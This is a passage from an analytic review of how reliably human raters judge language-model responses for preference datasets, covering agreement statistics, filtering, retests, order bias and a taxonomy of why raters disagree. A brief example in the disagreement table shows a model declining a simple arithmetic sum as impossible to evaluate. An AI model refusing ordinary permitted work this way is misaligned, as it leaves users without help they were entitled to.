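| HelpSteer2 | Three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5 | Quadratic weighted kappa of the score differences | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, unfiltered | Three to five raters per pair; six strengths, no tie | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.489 |
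| Broukhim and colleagues, text | About nine raters scored each response from 1 to 100 | ICC for a single rater | 0.241 |

The agreement figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and MultiPref are not directly comparable. Anthropic's 63% would convert to a kappa of 0.26, close to MultiPref's 0.268, but MultiPref's figure was calculated with partial credit for near misses on a graded scale, and it includes ties. OpenAI left out every comparison on which either person was indifferent, which removed many of the hardest pairs. OpenAI and Anthropic also compared raters with researchers, and OpenAI had kept only raters who agreed with its researchers often enough.

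Agreement figures for the same collection can differ widely. Wang and colleagues give a weighted kappa of 0.791 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, about twice the 0.389 that Zhang and colleagues report. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back because they were studying disagreement. They also measured agreement on the difference between two ratings, which contains the errors of both. The higher figure better describes the cleaned ratings, while the lower one is a better guide to how often a new rater would give the same preference.

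### One hundred prompts, read and heard

Most of these figures are incidental results in papers about something else, but Broukhim and colleagues designed a study specifically about reliability. They tested whether people judge the same responses differently when they hear them instead of reading them. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, and converted both candidate responses in each exchange to audio with text-to-speech software. They drew a quarter of the exchanges from those whose two responses differed most in length.

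The study recruited 106 people in the United States through the online panel Prolific at $12 an hour and randomly assigned each to read or listen to responses. An initial check paired a sensible response with a nonsensical one and excluded the 12 people who preferred the nonsensical one. The remaining 94 each judged up to 20 pairs. They read or heard the two responses in an order that varied between raters and rated each on a slider from "terrible" (1) to "perfect" (100) without seeing the number. Then they chose the better response or declared a tie. Each response received eight to ten ratings in each format.

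The ICC for a single rater was 0.241 for text and 0.312 for speech, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ICC for the average of about nine raters was 0.738 for text and 0.806 for speech. By the guideline the researchers used, a single rater's reliability is poor in both formats, while the nine-rater average is good for speech and just short of good for text.

In both formats, raters scored the response they encountered second about 2.6 points higher. Many interfaces show text responses side by side, so the size of this effect may be different there. The result supports one of the two explanations Wang and colleagues offered for why their raters preferred the second response more often. A shared bias towards the last response raises agreement when every rater sees the same order and lowers it when the order varies.

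The average rating did not drift over the session, although readers spent about 16% less time per pair after roughly every six pairs they completed. Broukhim and colleagues interpret this as a sign of practice rather than fatigue. The evidence is partial, because a tired rater who moves the slider carelessly around the same point would also keep a steady average. Comparing agreement on early and late pairs would be a stronger test. Readers' sessions lasted 27 minutes on average, so the study provides little evidence about people who judge responses all day.

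Readers and listeners preferred the same response on 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than chance. This is weak evidence that hearing a response changes its appeal, because agreement within each group was little better. In a follow-up analysis of 30 prompts, two random halves of the readers picked the same winner only 54% of the time. The researchers' statistical model provides stronger evidence, since it fitted the ratings significantly better when the effect of hearing could differ from prompt to prompt.

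One result from this study shows that a coding decision can hide agreement. For text, the nominal alpha of the choices was 0.031, which indicates almost no agreement beyond chance. But the labels A and B recorded the order on the screen, and half of the raters saw the responses in the reverse order. If every rater preferred the response with the better recipe, those who saw it first would choose A and those who saw it second would choose B. The table would then show an even split, and alpha would be about zero despite complete agreement. When the researchers accounted for the order and counted a tie as a smaller disagreement than opposite winners, alpha for the same choices was 0.217.

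### How much more raters help

The rise from 0.241 to 0.738 follows from a formula that psychologists have used for over a century, the Spearman-Brown formula. Set the total variance of one rater's scores to 1. A share ρ comes from differences between responses, and the remaining 1 − ρ comes from raters and everything else. Averaging *k* raters leaves the first part as it was. If the raters' deviations are independent, it divides the second part by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

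$$\rho_k=\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)/k}=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.241 and the study's average of 8.9 text raters, this gives 0.74, as reported. Three raters would give 0.49 and four 0.56, so a developer would need four to reach at least 0.5. Ten would give 0.76, and reaching 0.90 would take 29. Later raters add less because averaging has already removed most of the independent error.

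A larger panel does not remove a bias that its members share. Single judgments with a reliability of 0.24 can still be useful for training, because a reward model learns from thousands of pairs and errors on different pairs partly cancel. OpenAI usually collected only one judgment per comparison, but taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

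### What filtering does to the statistic

Some of the highest agreement figures cover only judgments that the developer kept because they agreed with each other. In HelpSteer2-Preference, weighted kappa was 0.489 before filtering. NVIDIA raised it to 0.843 by keeping the three most similar judgments of each pair of responses and dropping the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart. Removing near-ties then raised it to 0.878.

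The filter has such a large effect because it keeps the votes that are most similar. If five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three votes would always match. Keeping the three most similar votes would then give 100% agreement on every pair, even though nobody had read the responses. NVIDIA's filter had less room to create agreement, because raters chose among six strengths of preference and there were sometimes only three raters. Its raw kappa was also already far above zero. Even so, the filter would have raised kappa without removing any mistakes.

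A developer may reasonably filter the data to train only on pairs with a clear winner, and 0.878 then describes the consistency of those labels. The 0.489 figure is a better guide to how often two of the raters would agree on a new pair. A paper that reports only the filtered value makes its raters look more consistent than a paper that reports raw judgments, even if the raters are the same.

### Easy pairs and hard pairs

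Raters also agree more when the items differ more in quality. OpenAI's agreement rates ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient raters compared two random samples from the same trained model, to about 85%, when the most proficient raters compared a weaker model's summary with a human one. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons, but those judgments were not independent.

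Broukhim and colleagues found the same pattern when they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate the text responses and then sorted the prompts by the gap between its two ratings. In the fifth of prompts with the narrowest gaps, one person's rating picked the same winner as the full panel 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. In the fifth with the widest gaps, it did so 78% of the time. They suggest using two raters instead of three for wide-gap prompts, which would cut the cost of judging those prompts by a third.

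The ICC formula shows this dependence directly, because its numerator is the variance between responses. On the 30 prompts of one follow-up, the text ratings had a variance of 59 between responses, 171 between raters and 470 from everything else, which gives a single-rater ICC of 0.085. With the same raters and the same noise, a variance of 204 between responses would have given 0.24. On a different set of 30 prompts, the ICC was 0.147. The lower values probably arose because the responses to these prompts differed less in quality, at least in this sample. The paper attributes them to using 30 prompts instead of 100, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less certain and does not by itself lower it.

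Near-ties become more common as models improve, as they did in the Llama 2 data, and even careful raters often disagree on them. Agreement can therefore fall during a project even if the raters have not become worse.

### How accurate a reward model can be

Developers often test a reward model by checking how often it picks the response that one rater chose. Since raters disagree with each other, no model can reach 100%, and the agreement rate gives an idea of the limit. Suppose that on every pair the same share *m* of people prefer the more popular response. Two raters agree when both pick it or both reject it, so

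$$m^2+(1-m)^2=0.63$$

The solution is *m* ≈ 0.755, so a perfect predictor of the majority would match a single rater only about 75% of the time. That is still more often than two raters match each other, because only one side of the comparison is noisy.

The 75% limit assumes that raters split in the same proportion on every pair. If they are instead unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 74%, two raters still agree 63% of the time (0.26 + 0.37). Even a perfect predictor matches a rater on only half of the divided pairs, so its limit is also 63%. All other mixtures lie in between, so a 63% agreement rate alone puts the limit somewhere between 63% and 75%. The calculation is rough for Anthropic's data because it assumes that both people come from the same pool.

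At OpenAI's 72% agreement, the same reasoning gives a limit between 72% and 83%, and repeated judgments can narrow that range. Taking the most common answer of three raters should raise agreement with a fourth person to about 78% if every pair had the same split, but leave it at 72% if pairs were either unanimous or evenly divided. OpenAI observed 77%, with researchers as the fourth person. Its summaries thus seem to have been closer to the first case, in which most pairs had a moderate majority and many individual raters voted against it.

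A reward model with 70% accuracy may therefore be mediocre or close to perfect, depending on how often raters agree on the pairs in its test. The Llama 2 reward model was much less accurate on near-ties than on clear preferences, probably as much because of the labels as because of the model.

### Agreement between people and models

When a language model takes the place of a rater, it tends to agree with people more where people agree with each other. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using the classification of political texts, not preferences between responses. For 14 published studies, 13 language models and three doctoral students sorted the same 100 texts, and 165 crowdworkers also took part. The models agreed with the students more where the students agreed with each other, and disagreements clustered on the same texts.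 Clearer instructions raised agreement among the students and between students and models.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models agree with attentive people about as well as attentive people agree with one another, and better than crowdworkers do. The three students were the researchers, and they drafted most of the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models. That could have made the instructions unusually easy for models to apply, but the main results held for three studies with their original instructions.

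*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether a model can replace a human rater. It repeatedly draws three human judgments of each item, swaps one for the model's, and compares alpha before and after. On 300 preference pairs from MultiPref, alpha among people was 0.28. It rose to 0.33 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one person and fell to 0.12 with the small Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the three pairs of judges on each panel include the model, so the rise to 0.33 implies an alpha of roughly 0.36 between Gemini and a person. Gemini therefore agreed with people more than they agreed with each other, as a good predictor of the majority should. Omar and colleagues warn that the test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the raters.

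A poor model judge is easy to recognise when human raters agree closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from a very small language model between 0 and 100. The ICC of their average was 0.996, which by the Spearman-Brown formula means about 0.97 for a single rater. This is far above any value in the table, perhaps because the small model's answers ranged from usable to nonsensical. Two small models from 2024 then scored each answer three times. They repeated their own scores exactly in 97% and 92% of cases, but their correlations with the human average were only 0.275 and 0.340, too low to be explained by noise in the human scores.

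Unreliable human scores could explain a judge's low correlations with them. If the human scores were as unreliable as one reader's in Broukhim and colleagues' study, which had a reliability of 0.241, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.49, the square root of 0.241. A correlation of 0.34 would then be fairly good, because it is about 70% of that maximum.

Omar and colleagues' test has a similar weakness, because it lets alpha fall further when people agree less. The allowed fall is a tenth of the distance between the human value and 1. Where people reach 0.90, alpha may fall by only 0.01, so the model has to agree with people almost as well as they agree with each other. At MultiPref's 0.28, it may fall by 0.07. Leaving sampling error aside, a model whose alpha with people is 0.17 would pass.

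When human alpha is lower still, a judge that ignores the responses can pass the test. Replacing one of three people with a random judge leaves one pair of people and two pairs that agree only by chance, so alpha falls to a third of its value. An alpha of 0.28 would fall by 0.19, well beyond the tolerance, but an alpha of 0.10 would fall by less than 0.07, within the tolerance of 0.09. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a random judge began to pass only when human alpha was below 0.1. They advise against using the test when human alpha is under 0.2. MultiPref meets that minimum, but their preference datasets for generated images, video and speech do not, with alphas between 0.01 and 0.12.

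## Whether the same rater gives the same answer twice

Two raters may disagree because they want different things, or because either of them might have answered differently on another day. Asking the same raters again helps separate these explanations. In the blue sky example, a 62% preference for the plain explanation could come from raters who each choose it 62% of the time, or from two groups whose members always give the same answer. About 53% of raters would repeat their choice a week later in the first case (0.62² + 0.38²), and all of them would in the second. Two different raters would agree about 53% of the time in either case, so agreement between raters doesn't distinguish the two.

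The same problem affects ratings. In Broukhim and colleagues' follow-up, differences between responses and in how generously each rater scored overall together explained less than half of the variance in the text ratings. The rest mixes raters' lasting tastes for particular responses with momentary error, and only repeat ratings could separate the two.

Asking a rater the same question twice is an imperfect test. Raters who remember their earlier answer may copy it, and raters who have learned something since may rightly change it. Repeats also don't detect consistent biases, such as always mistaking length for care.

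Most preference datasets contain no repeated comparisons. A repeat costs as much as a new comparison and adds no new pair to the training data. Many datasets also lack reliable rater identifiers, so outsiders could not match a rater's two answers even if they existed.

### Similar items, different scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for pairs of similar prompts judged by the same person, using software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. In PRISM, participants scored chatbots' replies from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

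Both percentages are hard to interpret. An appendix gives a PRISM rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, from a pool of about 44,000 pairs. The paper does not make clear how the researchers arrived at the smaller pool. Many of the pairs were also not true repeats. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. Where the responses differed, the rater may have given the better one a higher score.

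For PluriHarms, the researchers had to accept looser matches, with a similarity of 0.70 instead of 0.90, where 1 means identical. The 673 observations came from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought four of those pairs deserved different scores. One of the four paired a question about how a school records grades with a question about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, the rater gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, as the researchers expected, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases. Counting those as consistent would lower the inconsistency rate to about 20%.

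### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues take their explanation from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated, which suggested that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Psychologists later showed that people also form preferences as they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, their choices differ depending on whether they read about a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate.

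The researchers derive four types of response from this work. A non-attitude is an answer from a rater who has no preference. A constructed preference is one the rater forms while answering, so it depends on which considerations stand out. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a confusing scale or a rater who did not read the text. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, even if their view is not yet settled.

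The researchers then took 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical but the same rater's scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified each case by its content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it.

| Type | Example | Scores from one rater | Cases out of 44 | Recommended treatment |
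|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply to whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 | 1 | Use for training |

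These counts do not show how common each type is. The researchers selected only inconsistent cases, which excluded everyone who gave stable scores, and stability is one of their main signs of a genuine preference. They also classified the cases themselves, and they acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They present this as support for the taxonomy, but they had used the content to decide the type, so the result is partly circular.

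Some of the 44 cases may not be repeats over time. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants saw replies from up to four different models to their opening message, then two replies at once from a single model to each later message. A model can easily produce the same short reply twice. In one case, a user thanked the model for its advice and gave the same reply, which mentioned investing money, scores of 100 and 50. The user probably typed the message once and scored two identical texts on the same screen. Scoring them differently would still be odd, but it would not show that a preference changed between occasions. The greeting is a stronger example because its three scores must have come from at least two separate turns.

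PluriHarms tested whether wording changed people's judgments, using the three pairs of prompts the researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7% of observations, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat such gaps as constructed preferences. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a rater might have read "maximize reactor power output" as ordinary engineering.

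### What filtering changed

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistent raters skew the results in one direction. To support this, they sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected among random prompts scored by the same person. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across all topics, which the researchers treat as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

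Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

This ratio does not measure whether a rater gives the same answer twice. Suppose one privacy prompt asks how to secure a social media account and another asks how to track a former partner. A rater who scores them 5 and 95 for harm would look less consistent than one who finds the whole subject dangerous and scores both 95. The measure may therefore class people who condemn whole topics as more consistent, which would help explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm scores.

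The filter also removed half of the raters. According to the appendix, labels changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half judged them, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Labels for prompts near the cutoff can change whenever the panel does, so these counts should be compared with the count for a random half of the raters, which the paper does not report. The researchers also did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they call the effect of filtering on reward models an open question.

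### Inattention and noise

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that scores are inconsistent even among raters who pass attention checks and do well on unambiguous items, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and type of content. This makes general carelessness, a simpler explanation, less likely. It does not rule out lapses, because someone can pass every check and still move the slider carelessly for an item that seems trivial, such as a greeting.

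Another objection is that existing statistical methods can handle unreliable raters, for example by giving each rater a separate error rate. The researchers accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that can be worth training on. But they argue that the four types need different remedies, and that one noise model with more parameters would hide the difference between an answer with no information and an answer that depends on the wording. They also argue that ordinary noise models handle errors biased towards leniency poorly. This second argument depends on the ratio of variances, so it is weaker than the first.

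Non-attitudes, or answers given without a real preference, may do little harm in pairwise comparisons if nothing biases the choice. When raters have no preference between two greetings and choose at random, a Bradley-Terry model correctly gives the greetings nearly equal scores. Average preferences can also be stable when individual raters' answers are not. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a collection of people's preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, preferences estimated from random halves of the data matched closely, with a reliability of at least 0.966. This doesn't rule out a bias common to all the raters, because both halves would share it.

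Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items during ordinary data collection. Their cheapest version repeats 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. If five people each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per item, repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They say that 15 to 20 repeats per person are enough for a reliable estimate, but this is optimistic for two-way choices. With 20 repeats and a true consistency of 70%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 20 percentage points, so a developer could identify only the most erratic raters.

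### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides more direct evidence about preferences between model outputs, from a small retest. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, but it had access to stored facts about the user for only one of them. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

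The raters preferred the same response again in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases where they had originally called it "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%). The scale included "about the same", so some of the other 24 answers may have changed to a tie rather than reversed.

The sample is too small for firm conclusions. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the margin of error on the overall figure would be about 11 points. The difference between strong and slight preferences is 15 points, with a margin of about 22, so it could be due to chance. A real difference is still plausible, and the researchers left slight preferences out of their model tests because of the low consistency. OpenAI, by contrast, had kept its raters' low-confidence judgments.

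The reward model in this study correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, which the researchers describe as approaching the raters' consistency of 73.9%. As with agreement between raters, that consistency is not necessarily a limit on a model's accuracy, because a model that always predicted people's usual choice could be right up to about 85% of the time.

The 68% is close to the rates at which different people agreed with each other in older projects at Anthropic (63%) and OpenAI (72%). Much of the disagreement between raters might therefore come from individual raters changing their own answers. But the tasks were very different, and the participants in the retest judged answers about their own lives, so there is no second rater to compare them with.

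Evidence from other kinds of labeling is mixed. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled social influence techniques in texts and later repeated some of the labeling. They agreed with themselves more than with each other (an average alpha of 0.442, compared with 0.319 and 0.327 in the two rounds), but their self-agreement was still low. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated with their own earlier scores at only 0.579 and 0.419, while the two sets of new scores correlated with each other at 0.678. The two people may have come to understand the scale more similarly between rounds, in which case their inconsistency was partly an improvement.

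### The order of the responses

In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second response more often than the first, by about five points. Raters with no clear preference may have chosen by position, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Wang and colleagues report a similar tilt in the raters' separate helpfulness scores, where the second response scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. Either cause could affect both kinds of judgment, so this similarity does not show which one is responsible.

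The strength of the preferences is a better clue to whether raters were biased towards the later response. The second response won about 56% of the slight preferences (18.5% of all tasks, compared with 14.8% for the first) but only about 52% of the stronger ones. If the second responses were generally better, they should win at least as large a share of the strong preferences as of the slight ones. A bias towards the later response would mainly affect close calls, which is consistent with these figures. Broukhim and colleagues, who varied the order, also found a small advantage for the later response. Still, an unusual mix of models could produce the same pattern in NVIDIA's data.

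A retest can reveal that a rater favors one position only if it swaps the order of the responses. A rater who always picks the second response will look perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but will reverse every choice if it changes. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) swapped the order in its repeats, but asked raters how similar two model responses were, not which was better. After a substantial delay, every repeated score was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, even though agreement between raters was modest (an alpha of 0.373 for overall similarity). One point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, and order is less likely to affect a judgment of similarity than a choice of the better response.

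### Fatigue and strain

Raters in the social influence study became faster during the task, as Broukhim and colleagues' readers did. Their agreement with each other did not fall, so speeding up alone is poor evidence of fatigue.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a much larger effect of timing on sentiment labels for tweets. Kappa was 0.98 when all the raters labeled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.33 lower when their labels were more than a day apart. The long gaps were concentrated in later batches, and the researchers link this pattern to academic pressure on the raters. Time, workload and the choice of tweets may all have contributed to the lower agreement. The study did not include judgments of model outputs.

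Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful work could bias raters' preferences in a consistent direction. Raters who spend their days on distressing material might come to favor responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support over ones that move on to practical help. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences might shift together, and checks of agreement between raters would not reveal the shift.

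The paper illustrates the possible effect with assumed numbers. If 20% of judgments come from strained raters, and strain raises their chance of choosing the supportive response by 15 points, the overall preference for that response rises from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the supportive response a reward 0.12 higher than the alternative's. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the best policy's odds of writing the supportive response instead of the alternative would be about 3.3 times what they would be without that extra reward.

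None of this was measured in raters. The evidence of psychological strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who rank model responses. They predict that raters' preference for unconditional support grows with exposure to distressing content, but testing this would require companies' private records. Their other four predictions concern the outputs of trained models, which could differ for many reasons besides the raters' condition.

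Their planned pilot would compare three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model, on 200 prompts to see whether the proposed measures of emotional style work. It would not test the cause either. GPT-4o, not human raters, judged the new response pairs used in Tulu 3 8B's preference training. For a causal test, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review because it could retraumatise participants.

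## Why raters disagree, and how answers vary with who is asked

Having a rater repeat a judgment can show whether their choice is stable, but not why another rater chooses differently. Finding out why requires reading the responses the raters disagreed about. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues did this for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets for which they had obtained individual judgments.

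### Reading the disagreements

The researchers called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. For example, a pair is diverging if three raters call A slightly better and a fourth calls B much better, but not if two raters slightly prefer A and the other two slightly prefer B. HelpSteer2 raters scored each response separately, so the researchers treated a one-point gap between scores as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Raters had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

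The researchers used 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset, assigning more than one cause to a pair when several seemed to apply.

| Class | Cause | Example of a split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Two readings of "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
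| Style | Verbosity | 356 or 53 words about necklaces | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Rejecting or listing ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
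| Refusals | Capabilities | Declining or attempting an oddly spelled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One complies, one refuses | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, differently | Two replies to a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | The wrong algorithm for a mathematical problem | 14% | 24% |

The frequencies add up to about 160% in each dataset, so the average pair had about 1.6 causes of disagreement. The frequencies also depend on the prompts. MultiPref probably has so many more disputes about refusals because it includes prompts from the conversations in which Anthropic's workers tried to provoke harmful replies.

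One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift. The long response gives a numbered list of factors to consider, and the short one says that it depends on the individual's personal preference. Someone reading on a phone in a shop might want the short answer, while someone with no idea where to start might want the list. If two raters strongly prefer the long response and two strongly prefer the short one, none of them has necessarily made a mistake. The split could come from the difference in length, the difference in format, or the fact that the prompt doesn't say who the gift is for.

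Raters disagree about the prompt involving PostgreSQL, a database program, for a different reason, which is that they have to guess what the user wanted. In one response, the model plays the server and introduces itself as robust and scalable. In the other, it prints the program's command prompt and waits for input. A user who wants to practise typing commands can only use the second, while one who wants some role play might prefer the first. More raters would give a better estimate of how many people read the request each way, but they could not tell the developer what this user wanted.

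### How much of the disagreement is error?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual tastes rather than their mistakes. They estimate that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts affect more than 75% of them. The examples make this plausible, but the method cannot establish it.

The researchers inferred the raters' motives from the responses and the votes. None of the ten causes covers careless clicks, which leave no trace in the text, and the "errors" class is for errors in the responses. Almost any two responses differ in length or layout, so a coder can nearly always find a plausible reason other than carelessness for a split. The paper does not report how often the same differences appear in pairs on which raters agreed. If 38% of those pairs also had one long and one short response, verbosity would explain little of the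 disagreement.

Some disagreements in the other classes may also involve mistakes. The oddly spelled sum is three times nine minus seven, which equals 20, yet one response says it is impossible to evaluate. The taxonomy classifies the raters' split on this example as a disagreement about a model's capabilities, but a rater who preferred that response had arguably missed an easy calculation.

The number of diverging pairs is no better guide. Suppose one response is clearly better, and each of four raters has an independent 10% chance of picking the wrong one. They will disagree on 34% of such pairs, not far below the 39% in MultiPref. Raters probably make fewer mistakes than this on clear pairs, but when one dissenter is enough to make a pair count as diverging, even a small error rate produces a large share of diverging pairs.

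The coders agreed moderately well on the causes. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. With partial credit for overlapping sets, alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. The small sample is a bigger limitation. Most of the percentages are multiples of two, which suggests that they come from the 50 pairs per dataset. If so, the 38% for verbosity has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

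Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that raters may also disagree because they interpret a criterion differently, a cause that lies between taste and error. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each would give the same answers if asked again, so a retest would not reveal the problem. The remedy would be clearer instructions rather than a separate model for each rater. The necklace example could be such a case if one rater thought the task was to reward thoroughness.

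Asking MultiPref's raters to judge the diverging pairs again would show how much of the disagreement is stable. Until someone does, the taxonomy is best read as a list of things people could reasonably disagree about. That is enough reason not to treat every minority vote as an error, but it doesn't establish that most minority votes reflect considered preferences.

### What reward models learned from divided votes

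It matters for training whether a reward model can distinguish pairs that divide raters from pairs they agree on. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The model trained on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when most called a tie. The gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs and, oddly, grew to 1.34 on those where raters disagreed more strongly, with significant preferences on both sides. The researchers describe the scores for diverging pairs as akin to those for agreed preferences, but these gaps are roughly half to two thirds of the way from the gap for ties to the gap for agreed preferences.

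Bradley-Terry models trained on every vote instead of the majority's still could not distinguish diverging pairs from agreed ones. On MultiPref, training on every vote made a model less confident in general. Its average probability for the favored response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. The researchers measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than an agreed one. Bradley-Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, whether they were trained on every vote or only the majority's.

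The researchers' alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward. This gives a distribution for the difference between two rewards, which they divide into labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training fits the predicted probability of each label to the raters' votes.

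Suppose A scores 1 point higher than B on average. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call A slightly better and almost none will prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 40% will call A significantly better and 23% will prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give A the same 1-point lead in both cases.

This mean-and-variance model scored 0.615 at finding diverging pairs in MultiPref and 0.582 in HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicts how many raters will give each rating from 1 to 5, scored 0.648 in HelpSteer2. The best score on each dataset is about 0.16 higher than that of ordinary reward models. The mean-and-variance model picked the raters' preferred response as often as a Bradley-Terry model did (66.4% and 66.3% in MultiPref), so predicting the variance did not reduce its accuracy. But a score of 0.65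 means that a model puts a diverging pair and a non-diverging pair in the wrong order about a third of the time. A developer could use such a model to choose pairs for closer inspection, but not to sort a dataset automatically.

### Asking different people

All of HelpSteer2's raters lived in the United States, so large disagreements can arise within one country. Three datasets give more detail on which raters disagree with each other.

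PRISM has the widest geographical range. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited about 300 people each in the United States and Britain, matching each sample to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. They also recruited participants through 33 country-specific studies elsewhere, balanced by gender where possible. All participants were English speakers recruited through Prolific, and the sample still leans White, Western and educated.

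The ranking of PRISM's 21 models, all from 2023, depended on who judged them. Compared with the overall ranking, a small Mistral model rose seven places among participants in Africa, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because many models were nearly tied and so the order of the top ten also changed between random samples of 100 people. Participants also chose their own topics, which differed somewhat between groups, so regional differences in rank could reflect what people asked about as well as what they liked.

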